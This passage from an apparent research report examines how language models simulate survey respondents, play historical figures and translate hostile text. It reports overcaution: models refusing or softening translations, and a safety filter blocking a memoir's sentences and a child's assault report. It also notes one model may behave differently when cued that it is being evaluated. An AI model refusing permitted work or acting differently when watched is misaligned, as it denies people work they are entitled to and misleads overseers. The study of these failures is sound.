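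When the models estimated the percentages, the order reversed for the two larger pairs, and the 7B models were about even. The post-trained Olmo 3 32B had less than half as much error when it predicted the percentages as when it simulated respondents. It evidently had information about public opinion that its simulated respondents' answers did not reflect.

The models also got the size of the differences between groups wrong. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their true size, while post-trained models doubled them. If two groups differ by 20 points, a base model would show a gap of about 14 points and a post-trained model about 40.

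Post-training can both soften hostility and exaggerate differences between groups. Lyman and colleagues measured what speakers say about other people, while this survey asked about the economy. Republicans simulated by a post-trained model could all favour low taxes in much the same words and still be too polite about Democrats.

### Does estimation remove the conflict?

Stating a figure directly avoids most of this conflict when a client wants only a number. A model can state that 37% of white evangelicals support same-sex marriage without simulating any respondents, so it doesn't have to write several hundred arguments against gay couples. It reports the view, as PRRI does, rather than voicing it through a persona that might moralise or decline to answer.

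The figure still has to be right, and even Claude Opus 4.6 assigned about 14 of every 100 respondents to the wrong answer. Its error was 0.12 for Democrats and for very liberal people, 0.16 for Republicans and 0.17 for very conservative people. The estimates were therefore less accurate for conservatives, whose views a pollster might most suspect a model of softening. All the questions were about economics, so the study doesn't show whether estimates of prejudice are as accurate. A model may also be repeating a published poll, which the client could look up.

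Many clients need written responses as well as figures. A charity testing a leaflet on sceptical churchgoers needs to see how they might respond to particular passages, which a percentage can't show. When the model writes as one of those churchgoers, the duties to remove bias and to represent the community faithfully both apply again. The charity could estimate the percentages and then simulate a few respondents in those proportions. This would produce fewer hostile texts and keep the balance of opinion about right, but each simulated churchgoer could still be too mild or too crude.

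### Answers that other people would approve of

Real respondents soften their views too, giving the answers they expect others to approve of. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues found something similar when models took a personality test without a persona. GPT-4 gave fairly middling answers when it saw one question at a time. When it saw 20 together, its scores moved towards the more likeable end of every trait, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations. Telling a model that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers even when it saw only one question. Reversing the wording of the questions roughly halved the effect.

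Chapala and colleagues looked for the same bias in models used to simulate survey respondents. For nine of their ten ANES questions, they labelled the answer society tends to approve of, then measured how much further the simulated population leaned towards it than the real one. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum, the average gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's gap on racial diversity was 0.43. There were exceptions, such as same-sex marriage, where Llama 3.1 70B chose "favour" less often than real respondents did.

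They then tried four ways to rewrite the prompts:

- Neutral wording in the third person asked what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think.
- Reverse-coding turned the question round, for example by asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- A priming text told the model to value logic and evidence.
- A preamble asked for sincerity and promised that nobody would judge the answers.

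The neutral third-person wording worked best, narrowing the average gap by about a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B and a quarter for GPT-4.1 mini, but it widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B. Reverse-coding gave inconsistent results, partly because some questions can't be reversed without changing their meaning. The preamble asking for sincerity, which is standard in surveys of people, increased GPT-4.1 mini's bias by about a third. Chapala and colleagues suggest that such a request may act as a cue that the model is being evaluated, though they did not test this.

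On every labelled question, the approved answer was also the more left-wing one, so the gap could partly be political slant. That explanation seems weaker for drug addiction, where GPT-4.1 mini still had a gap of 0.30 even though the subject hardly divides left from right in the survey. Some ANES respondents may also have hidden their prejudices, in which case a simulation that matched the survey exactly would still show too little prejudice.

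### Too much identity or too little

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the characteristics of real respondents and had the models predict their answers to questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They compared the models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics.

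The table was right about 59% of the time on the American questions, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, models that gave single answers were 14 to 22 points less accurate than the table. Researchers therefore learned nothing about an individual from a simulated respondent that they couldn't have learned more easily from old survey data.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. The measure is 0 if knowing the group doesn't help predict answers and 1 if everyone in each group answers alike. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but about 67% in one model's answers. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so someone who relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude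 that Americans are sharply divided by politics on this question. Larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as small ones.

Asking for a probability for each answer, which resembles estimation, brought the totals much closer to the real ones. But the exaggeration remained, and it rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American questions. The same prompt can therefore give a pollster a good national figure and an exaggerated picture of each community.

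*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found almost the reverse in Mistral 7B, a small base model. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt, such as a young Democrat with an older Republican, moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their total error. In one example, the model predicted a 1.7-point gap between two age groups when the real gap was 11 points. The model's internal activity did distinguish the groups, but the model made little use of this information when it answered. In parts of the network, groups of Americans with similar opinions had similar representations, although this pattern was weak and unstable for combinations of race and religion.

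The difference between base and post-trained models explains only part of this conflict, because a post-trained version of Mistral 7B also barely reacted to identity. The models also differ in size and age, and Robbani read the probabilities of answer letters instead of collecting written answers. It is unwise to assume that an unfamiliar model errs in one direction or the other.

Political labels seem to influence simulated answers the most. When Chapala and colleagues tested each of their eight characteristics on GPT-4.1 mini, only ideology and party did much to reproduce the differences between real subgroups. Church attendance and race did far less. A pollster who wants to simulate a religious community, such as Latter-day Saints, may therefore get the answers of a generic conservative instead.

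### Right about more people, wrong about the total

In the earlier example of Fortune 500 executives, the model that was right about more individuals gave the less accurate overall proportion. Changing the prompt can have the same effect.

Huang and Lee (2026) observed this with real data in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. Three models predicted how 340 GSS respondents had answered two questions about vaccines. Prompt changes such as naming a person's party first, or laying out the profile as a formal survey record, raised agreement with individuals' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, though many of the gains were too small to be certain. On the question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal layout and wording raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals but moved its overall percentages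 further from the real ones. The same change brought the percentages of GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the real ones.

The models made larger errors on whether vaccines are safe, and in opposite directions. Among the real respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4 mini predicted that everybody would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. A health department would see no need for a vaccination campaign if it relied on GPT-5.4 mini, but would prepare for widespread distrust if it relied on Claude.

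Claude's average error was 1.6 steps on the five-point scale for Republicans and 0.6 for Democrats. It probably relied on a stereotype of Republicans as hostile to vaccines. So post-training doesn't always hide an unpopular view, and a model may still exaggerate one when it concerns medicine rather than a protected group.

All three models almost never gave the neutral answer. Huang and Lee suggest that many people who choose it have no opinion, and that a model given a profile infers a position anyway. Third-person wording helped two of the models that Chapala and colleagues tested, but Huang and Lee found that it made the percentages worse in three of their six combinations of model and question. Prompt advice evidently doesn't transfer well between models and questions, so each simulation needs its own check.

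### When models agree and are wrong

Agreement among several models does not guarantee that their result is right. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested six models on 60 questions across 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, so they often agreed on a wrong figure. If post-training softens the same view in every model on the market, a pollster who compares them will find that they agree and may miss the distortion.

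Comparisons between groups are slightly more accurate than figures for a single group. On average, the combined figures were off by 20 points for a single country and by 17 for a difference between two countries. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancels out in a comparison. For example, if every model's estimate of support for a view is 15 points too low in both community A and community B, true figures of 60% and 20% become 45% and 5%, but the difference is still 40 points.

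The best results in the field include a test, cited by Anthis and colleagues, on 70 preregistered experiments. GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects, after a statistical adjustment. This may be partly because an experiment's effect is a difference between groups that received different treatments, so any softening of the answers that applies equally to both groups cancels out.

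Softening often won't affect communities equally, though. In the earlier preference-training example, the same pressure on both communities cut the difference between them from 40 points to 16. Only human data can reveal an error like that. Zerhoudi measured each question's average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' figures for the other five, which reduced the average error for those five from 19 points to 13. A pollster could similarly interview a few real communities and use the results to correct the simulated figures for the rest.

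### Who is harmed when a prejudice is under-reported?

Suppose the view in that example is that gay people should not teach in schools, and a city council sees in a simulation that 20% of community A hold it, when the real figure is 60%. The council decides that A's schools need no special attention. A gay teacher there then complains of harassment to officials who believe such hostility is rare. The softening was supposed to protect people like him, but it removed evidence that would have supported his complaint. If he belongs to the community, he also has fewer ways to avoid the people who hold the view.

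Leaving the view out of the survey also harms the group being represented. Nobody will answer the arguments of members who hold the view, because those arguments don't appear in the results. Members who reject the view and are trying to change their neighbours' minds will struggle to persuade a funder that their neighbours hold it.

Softening can also fail groups that are not minorities. In Lyman and colleagues' comparison, the harsher words were aimed at Republicans, and post-trained models reproduced little of the difference. A Republican who suspected that other Americans despised the party would find less support for that suspicion in the simulation than in the real survey.

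Over-reporting prejudice also causes harm. A simulation that reports 60% when the true figure is 20% unfairly damages the community's reputation and may frighten gay people away from neighbours who would have welcomed them. It could also persuade undecided members that prejudice is normal where they live.

The harm from a hostile text depends on who reads it, so it is easier to contain than the harm from a wrong figure. A pollster who needs emulation can keep the several hundred simulated answers in a restricted file, compare the totals with real interviews, and publish only the corrected percentages. This gives the gay teacher his evidence without making anyone read 180 invented reasons why he should lose his job.

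## Chatbots that speak as a person with contested views

A teacher who has pupils question a chatbot can't hide its hostile answers from them, as a pollster can by publishing only percentages, because the exercise is to talk to the chatbot. The pupils hear the hostile views in the first person, which may persuade or hurt them.

The conversation also has many turns. If a model has a 5% chance of dropping its role in any one reply, it has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 replies (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same calculation applies to the chance of a gratuitous insult.

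Accuracy also means something different for a single character, which can't match a community's split of 37 to 63 the way a simulated panel can. A portrayal of a dead politician has to match the record of what he said and did. A character who stands for a living group will make its members seem more alike than they are unless something else shows how they differ.

Schools and museums already use such chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes a teacher, Nate Fairchild, who gave his eighth-grade class a chatbot posing as Elie Wiesel while they studied Wiesel's Holocaust memoir. At the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in North Dakota, which opened in July 2026, visitors talk to a life-sized Roosevelt on a screen.

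### Asserting, reporting and performing

Someone who asserts a view presents it as true and is responsible for it. Someone who reports a view says only that somebody else holds it, while a performer speaks it in a role without claiming it as their own.

| Act | Example | What the speaker vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting | "Black and white children belong in separate schools." | That the view is right |
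| Reporting | "He told voters that Black and white children belong in separate schools." | That he said so |
| Performing | In character: "Black and white children belong in separate schools." | In pure fiction, nothing. In a history lesson, that he would have said something like it |

A chatbot can use the same words to assert a view or to play a character who holds it. The only difference is the frame, which is whatever lets the audience know that the chatbot is playing a role.

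A defender of a chatbot that accurately portrays a segregationist can argue that performers have nothing to answer for because they assert nothing. Performers don't have to answer for the truth of the views they voice, and nobody thinks that an actor who plays Iago has slandered Desdemona. But their words have other effects. If an actor playing a doctor recommends a fatal dose and a viewer takes it, the programme's makers can't escape blame by saying he was acting, at least if they could have foreseen the danger. And a Black pupil may know that she is talking to a chatbot and still mind hearing that she belongs in another school.

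When visitors forget that a chatbot is playing a role, they are mostly responsible if they ignored clear reminders, but a designer who worked to make them forget has a much weaker excuse. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes the Roosevelt exhibit as engineered "to sustain the illusion of a living historical presence", with staging, lighting and spatial sound. Its designers also took care to make it accurate. The system draws on about 300,000 archival records, and when a visitor raises a present-day topic, it looks for a parallel that Roosevelt dealt with.

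President Trump, who opened the library, asked the Roosevelt chatbot whether the Panama Canal was Roosevelt's greatest achievement. Novak (2026) reports in *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal* that it called the canal "one of my proudest battles". That answer probably hurt nobody. A chatbot that spoke as a segregationist would be much harder to defend if it were presented the same way, although the designers could at least keep it from talking to children, because visitors to the exhibit swipe a bracelet that gives their name and age.

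Presenting a chatbot's words as a performance also excuses some mistakes more than others. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a museum experiment with a chatbot that played Pelle the Conqueror, the hero of a Danish novel about poor workers. If Pelle claims to love sushi, the mistake matters less than it would in the museum's own factual voice. That seems right for a fictional character, but when a chatbot plays a real politician in a history lesson, pupils take the portrayal as evidence of what he thought, as the teacher intends. Saying that the chatbot is only performing is therefore a decent reply to the charge that it endorses segregation, but it doesn't answer the charge that it misrepresents a segregationist.

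### What Moral RolePlay measured

Models also find it difficult to give an exact performance of an unpleasant person. *Too Good to be Bad* measured this with a test called Moral RolePlay, which uses 800 fictional characters from 325 scenes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the test has 200 at each level. The prompt told each tested model that it was an expert actor, then gave it the character's profile and the scene to continue. Language models acting as raters looked for lapses from the character's traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a portrayal is

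S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the total severity of all the lapses, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with ten turns and two lapses, of severity 4 and 2, scores 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1.

| Moral level | Mean score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
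| Selfish | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Nearly three quarters of the fall in scores comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the selfish ones, so models already have trouble with characters who are selfish but not malicious. Wording the prompt in the first or third person made little difference. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help, and slightly lowered the scores at every level except the top one.

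The whole fall of 0.59 points is about equal to the deduction for a single lapse of the mildest kind. The last term of the formula also complicates the comparison. It accounts for the fact that longer dialogues give a model more chances to slip, but a model that gave its villains four fewer turns would lose 0.6 points even if every line were in character.

The way the models failed is more informative than their average scores. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their meeting into a shouting match, with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, which had the best score for villains (2.96, against about 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.1), kept it a battle of wits. *Too Good to be Bad* suggests that safety training may discourage deceit more than plain aggression. Newer models have replaced both, but a teacher should still watch for this fault. Successful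 segregationist politicians could be charming and sound reasonable, and pupils who meet a simulated segregationist who only rants may not recognise the same ideas when somebody presents them politely.

Results for villains are an imperfect guide to how well models portray people who sincerely hold contested views. Moral RolePlay's heaviest penalties among villain traits were for hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and a sincere believer needn't have any of them. A Jehovah's Witness who opposes same-sex marriage may be honest, generous and sure that she is right. Moral RolePlay might well class her as flawed but good, or better, and models scored well on characters at those levels. But the test concerns character traits. A faithful portrayal also has to get her beliefs right, and a model could capture her kindness perfectly while leaving out what she thinks about marriage.

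The raters might miss that omission. If a segregationist's profile lists him as courteous, proud and stubborn, a model could give him all three traits but make him favour gradual integration, and a rater that compares the dialogue with the listed traits would find little wrong. The raters are also language models, so they may score the milder politician higher. A historian who knew the segregationist's speeches would spot the problem at once.

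Post-training accounts for part of the gap between moral and immoral characters. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3.1 32B from before and after preference training. On their scale, which differs from Moral RolePlay's, the gap grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points, so about 60% of the final gap existed beforehand. The gap grew much more on the part of the score that measures fidelity to the character, from 2.44, which could have been chance, to 9.66. Fidelity rose slightly for moral characters and fell by almost half for immoral ones, from 13.44 to 7.01. The earlier version had already gone through instruction tuning, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the original gap came from that stage or from immoral characters being harder to write.

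### Historical figures who apologise

The 2023 Historical Figures app, whose Himmler expressed regret, also produced the closest known case to the segregationist. Futurism reported that its version of Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, answered a question about slavery with "No, I do not support slavery". Its Andrew Jackson, who owned nearly 100 slaves at the height of his presidency, claimed to have treated everyone fairly "regardless of their race". Zane Cooper, a researcher who tried the app, told The Washington Post that the figures seemed to have "hired the same PR consultants".

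One cause is filtering. The app's developer, Sidhant Chadda, said he dropped any reply he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, according to NDTV, so the remaining replies are milder than the full set. The filter also missed some hateful content. The Jerusalem Post reports that the app's Hitler called the murder of the Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary", claiming that they had threatened Germany. The portrayal invented remorse that Hitler never showed and still repeated his libel, so it both misrepresented history and demeaned Jews.

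Chadda had a more interesting defence for the app's Himmler, who in some conversations denied any part in the Holocaust. He argued that real people aren't always honest and that a politician will give a political answer. He has a point, since a faithful portrayal of a liar has to include lies. If the segregationist used to tell reporters that he bore Black people no ill will, a faithful chatbot should say the same. But the chatbot should tell only lies that the person told, to the same kind of audience and in the same period. Davis defended slavery openly, so his chatbot's answer fails this test. Even an authentic lie leaves pupils with a false belief unless somebody corrects it, and the chatbot can't do that without breaking character.

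Jewish organisations objected to more than the app's accuracy. Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center asked whether neo-Nazis would flock to it, and a vice president of the Anti-Defamation League urged the developers to consider removing Nazi figures. A more accurate portrayal of Hitler would not have satisfied either of them and might have alarmed them more.

The Anne Frank chatbot on SchoolAI drew a similar objection, made on Frank's behalf. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the chatbot told Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, to remember the importance of learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame". Schönemann called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing". Better answers would fix the evasion, but they wouldn't address his objection to anybody using her voice for entertainment.

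Some chatbots err in the other direction. When a reporter questioned a simulated Barack Obama for Education Week's *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President’s Education Record* (2023), the chatbot was more likely to repeat his critics' views than his own. This fits the earlier argument that models often learn about people from what others write about them.

Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports on "talkie", a model trained only on documents from before 1931, which is one way developers might hope to avoid modern politeness. The headline calls the result exclusionary, racist and sexist, and the researchers cited in the article also found serious historical distortions. The distortions aren't surprising, because archives mostly preserve the words of people who could get into print or whose papers somebody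 kept.

### Chatbots that stand for living groups

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two invented characters who represent living people but, unlike a dead politician, have no record of their own to check. Amina is a refugee from Sudan in a camp in Chad. Abdalla commands a unit of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that Human Rights Watch and others have accused of crimes against humanity in Darfur. Aid workers could question Amina where a survey is impossible, and negotiators could rehearse talks with Abdalla.

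Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four real surveys and counted an answer as right if it matched the refugees' most common answer. She got 16 right. This method rewards a character who is typical in every respect. For example, 58% of the refugees had borrowed money, and Amina scored a point for saying that she had, although one character can't also represent the 42% who hadn't. Two of her four errors concerned education, and both made her more like the aid workers who would be questioning her. She said that she had been to school, but 77% of the women hadn't. She also said that her children were at school in Sudan in 2023, but 54% of households said theirs were not.

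Her manner had the same fault. She ended many answers with an offer such as "feel free to ask!", as a chat assistant would, and she quoted the share of women and children in the camp like a UN report. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* shows a version of her in a blue blazer.

Abdalla comes across as surprisingly agreeable. In a practice negotiation, he insisted that aid convoys needed military escorts, then welcomed a monitoring scheme without soldiers in his next reply. When the negotiator raised reports that his men were harassing civilians, he answered "I appreciate your concern". Talking with Amina, he agreed that the well-being of women and children was crucial, but she had to bring up the harm his forces had done.

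Albrecht judged the negotiation typical of armed groups, and some commanders may well talk to the UN like this. But he assessed Abdalla's answers by reading them and didn't score them against real negotiations, so the transcripts don't show whether the portrayal is too soft. If it is, negotiators who practise on Abdalla will be unprepared for the real commanders, a risk Albrecht acknowledges. The refugees who fled the RSF would also have reason to resent a portrayal that makes its commanders sound like aid workers.

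In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), Albrecht reports what aid practitioners, mediators and development experts said at a workshop on the two characters. One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees "can tell their stories". Others feared that the system might "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Albrecht doesn't identify any of the speakers as a refugee, so the objection that refugees can tell their own stories may not have come from a refugee. In *AI agents in global governance* (2025), he argues that virtual representatives could help groups that policy forums leave out.

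Albrecht proposes giving refugee-led organisations from Darfur the power to approve or change Amina. This would give her the authority to speak, which even a faithful portrayal can lack. Anybody could already talk to her online when he proposed this. The rule also works badly for Abdalla, because it would let the RSF veto an unflattering portrayal of its own commanders. For Abdalla, Albrecht recommends checking the answers against the known statements and behaviour of real fighters. That seems the better rule for any character whose group has harmed others.

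### Three ways to play the segregationist

Suppose a pupil asks the segregationist politician why Black children should go to separate schools. A model could take on his view in three ways.

The apologetic politician says he regrets the divisions of his time and only wanted local people to decide for themselves. Pupils come away thinking that segregation was a misunderstanding, and they can't explain why he won elections. A Black pupil is spared an insult, but she is told that hardly anyone meant the harm done to her grandparents. The educator Jean Darnell made a related complaint on PBS (2023) after she asked ChatGPT for a paper on Black history. She called the result "whitewashed". It started with slavery and touched only briefly on Jim Crow, the system of segregation laws.

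A chatbot that accurately reproduces a segregationist politician's views says that children of both races are happier apart, complains about federal judges, and asks whether the pupil's parents would want Washington to choose their child's school. Pupils can learn how he combined a popular complaint about distant government with a belief in white superiority, and how he avoided awkward questions. Some may also find him convincing, particularly if nobody in the room knows how to answer his arguments. A Black pupil has to listen to all this, perhaps while classmates watch her reaction. If she argues back, she has to supply the rebuttal that the lesson should have provided.

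In the third version, the politician gives the same answer, followed by a note outside the role. The note might explain that Southern states had long spent far less on Black schools, and that the Supreme Court had ruled in 1954 that separate schools were inherently unequal. Pupils see both the argument and what was wrong with it. The Black pupil still hears the insult, but she no longer has to answer it herself.

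SchoolAI's repaired Anne Frank has a bracketed note of this kind, but after the note about the Nazi regime, the character went straight back to talking about the goodness of people. A note adds facts but doesn't correct a portrayal that is too soft, so the role itself still has to be accurate. Pupils may also skip the notes, or start to resent them if one follows every reply. If the same model writes the notes during the conversation, they may contain the same errors as the role. A teacher or historian could instead write notes in advance for the arguments that the politician is bound to use.

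Good notes would also cite sources. In Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate*, the historian Ekaterina Babintseva objects that ChatGPT obscures the sources of its information, and warns against relying on a single narrative. The teachers SchoolAI consulted after the Anne Frank complaints also asked for direct citations. If a note cites the speech behind an argument, pupils can check whether the politician made that argument.

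Another way to avoid a single narrative is to add a second character. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) proposes this for a museum of working life, where separate chatbots could present the workers' and the factory owners' sides of their conflict. In the classroom, a Black parent who sued for equal schooling could answer the politician. This would be livelier than a note, but the model would have to invent a Black speaker too, with the risks that any outsider's portrayal carries. It might also suggest that the two sides had equally good arguments.

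Moral RolePlay and the press tests of the Historical Figures app examined what chatbots produce, not what pupils learn, so any ranking of the three versions is partly guesswork. The exact portrayal with notes seems best for a class with a teacher present. An exact portrayal without notes may suit a historian, or a negotiator practising on someone like Abdalla, because they come prepared and have asked for it. The apologetic version has few advantages in a history lesson.

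Instead of using a chatbot, a teacher could give the class a speech or interview by a segregationist politician, with notes. Plenty of these survive, and pupils would read the politician's actual words rather than invented ones. They would lose the chance to ask their own questions, which is the main thing a chatbot adds, but the teacher could decide beforehand which passages are worth the distress they may cause.

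## Translating contested, hostile and gendered language

A teacher can use an old speech instead of a chatbot, but a court needs a translation of what the witness said, even if it was impolite. Translators disagree about how much freedom they have.

Court interpreters have almost no freedom to soften what a speaker says. The codes described earlier forbid any change, so a crude insult has to stay crude. Because the judge and jury can't understand the original, they can't recover anything the interpreter leaves out.

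### The case for intervening

Literary translators have claimed more freedom, and some feminist translators a great deal more. The translation scholar Luise von Flotow opens *Feminist Translation* (1991), which discusses their work, with a line from *La Nef des sorcières*, a play that a group of feminists produced in Quebec in 1976: "Ce soir j'entre dans l'histoire sans relever ma jupe" ("Tonight I enter history without lifting my skirt"). A translator can render this literally or spell out the sexual meaning. Spelling it out is blunter than the French but may startle an English audience more.

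The University of Birmingham's *Feminist literary translation preliminary insights* (2026) describes two of the methods these translators used. "Supplementing" compensates for differences between languages. In French, for example, a writer can show that a person is a woman by adding a silent *e* to a participle, but a translator into English needs extra words to show this. "Hijacking" means "correcting" the source, particularly to bring out feminine or feminist aspects.

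Supplementing is compatible with fidelity because it restores something the author put in the original. Hijacking is harder to justify. *Theorizing Feminist Discourse / Translation* offers one defence, that a translator produces meaning just as an author does, so her part in transforming the text should be visible. On this view, translation resembles quotation or parody, and the translator owes fidelity to a project she shares with the writer.

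None of this does much to justify a model that softens a text without telling anyone. The feminist translators often worked with their authors, and they wanted readers to notice the changes. When a model tones down a sermon, the preacher hasn't agreed to it, and readers will assume the milder version is what the preacher said.

### Does translating a slur use it?

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the name of the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions it. Someone who uses a slur expresses contempt for the people it names, but a translator who renders it only passes on what somebody else said. If translation is therefore a kind of mention, a rule against hate speech gives a model no reason to refuse to translate a slur.

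Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, considers it debatable whether translation is strictly a case of mention, but is certain that the two are similar. There are several reasons for doubt:

- Quotation marks normally show that a word is only mentioned, but translations often have none. A court interpreter says "I" and means the witness, which is closer to performing a view than to reporting it. Everyone in the courtroom understands this, but a reader who finds a translated post copied onto another website may not.
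- A slur can hurt the people it names even inside quotation marks. This is a good reason to be careful about who has to hear it, though a weak one for changing the record of what was said.
- A translator who can't find an exact counterpart for a slur may pick a word that is too harsh. The translator can't excuse that word as quotation, because the speaker never said anything that strong.
- Some people want a translation in order to use it. A campaigner may want a leaflet against immigrants in a second language so that he can hand it out there, while a police officer may want the same leaflet translated as evidence.

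The argument from mention supports translating for the police officer much better than translating for the campaigner. A translator who only mentions contemptuous words does not express contempt, but can still help the campaigner spread it.

### When models refuse or soften hostile text

In ordinary translation work, human translators tend to keep the swearing. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the translation guidelines behind four collections of social media posts. The guidelines differed on slang, capitals and repeated letters, but under all four, translators were to replace open profanity with an equivalent in the other language. Under three, they were also to spell out words that the writer had masked with an asterisk, which is arguably unfaithful too, because it makes the text more explicit than the writer chose to make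 it.

Nishimwe and colleagues then had three language models translate the posts. Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of requests, depending on the collection, and up to 8% when the prompt included the guidelines, probably because the guidelines explicitly asked it to keep profanity. A user who asks for an exact translation may therefore get no translation.

Gemma 2 9B tended to soften vulgar language. A French speaker complained of a "réveil casse couille", which a human translator rendered as "a pain in the ass of a wake-up". Gemma wrote "a rough awakening". When given the guidelines, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", but it sometimes added swear words that were not in the source. Gemma's two versions scored 72.70 and 73.02 on a standard automatic measure of translation quality. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so a developer who relied on the score would not notice the softening.

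Keeping a swear word isn't always the faithful choice, though. For an English post warning people not to "fuck with" America, the human translator used an ordinary, non-obscene German idiom for picking a fight. By default, Gemma translated the phrase as "disturb", which is too mild. With the guidelines, it translated the verb literally, which sounds much more sexual in German than in English.

These are small models from 2024, and refusal rates differ widely between models. Models also refuse some rewriting tasks within a single language. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model asked to paraphrase sentences containing slurs occasionally refused the most offensive ones. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) tested how models polish people's messages. Llama 3.1 8B removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. It also declined to rewrite 7.5%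 of the messages in a toxicity dataset, and nearly all of those it declined were hostile or explicit. Qwen3 14B removed profanity from 26% and almost never declined. A clerk who has a model polish a translated statement could lose a slur even if the translation was exact.

### Who is left unprotected by a refusal

Tekgürler tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on a 1724 Ottoman memoir by Osman Agha, who had been captured in a war with Austria and held there for 11 years. The model left 208 of the 755 sentences untranslated. A second attempt recovered 34 of these, leaving 174, or 23% of the total. For a German version of the book, the share was 19%, so the cause was mostly the content rather than the obscurity of Ottoman Turkish.

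Most of the blocking came from a separate safety filter, which rated each request for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. It handled context badly. For example, it blocked a sentence in which the narrator accuses a man of violating a young woman who now fears she is pregnant, rating it as highly sexually explicit. It also blocked an account of soldiers murdering Muslims, told from the victims' side. In another sentence it apparently misread *kerhâne*, which means "brothel" in modern Turkish but "workplace" in Ottoman Turkish. With the filter off, the model correctly translated the word as "forge".

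Gemini blocked some text even with the filter off. It would not translate a passage that describes a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms, but did so when Tekgürler changed her age to twenty. That refusal is defensible, but Gemini also would not translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted. A rule meant to protect children could therefore stop a child from reporting a crime. Newer versions of Gemini may do better, but the test is easy to repeat, and any service that translates for courts or refugees should run it.

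Refusals can also let hate speech through. Moderators of a multilingual website can translate every post into English and run an English abuse classifier on the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, found that in 13 of 16 languages, the best version of this approach beat off-the-shelf classifiers run on the original text. The approach fails if the translation model refuses to translate abusive posts, because the classifier never receives them.

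Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful and the model refuses to translate ten of those 50. The refusal rate is 1%, but even a perfect classifier will miss a fifth of the hateful posts. The people those posts attack lose protection because the translation model was trained to avoid hateful language. Moderators could reduce the damage by having a person review every refused post, but that would create extra work, and posts from people describing their own abuse would often be among those sent for review.

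Further training on translation seems to be a better remedy. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate in every language that *Translate, then Detect* covered. Annotators checked a sample of the refused posts and found that the retrained model had translated each one validly. Abuse detection improved in 11 of 17 languages but got worse in some with little training data. For Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) proposes involving people in the translation process so that harmful expressions keep their cultural meaning. It reports that context-dependent toxicity is still hard to detect and that the work needs a wider range of annotators.

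Developers also test for the opposite fault, a translation that is more toxic than its source. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) measured this across 207 languages and concluded that its systems reliably preserve the toxicity of a text. Because the test sentences were not toxic to begin with, the result is good evidence that the systems don't add insults, but little evidence about whether they remove them.

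### Tone that drifts towards the middle

A translation can keep every fact and still make an angry speaker sound calm. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in style, specifically politeness, intimacy and formality, in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*. For each language, they used texts rated by native speakers to train a model that scores a text's style from 0 to 1. "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024 for politeness, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" 0.465.

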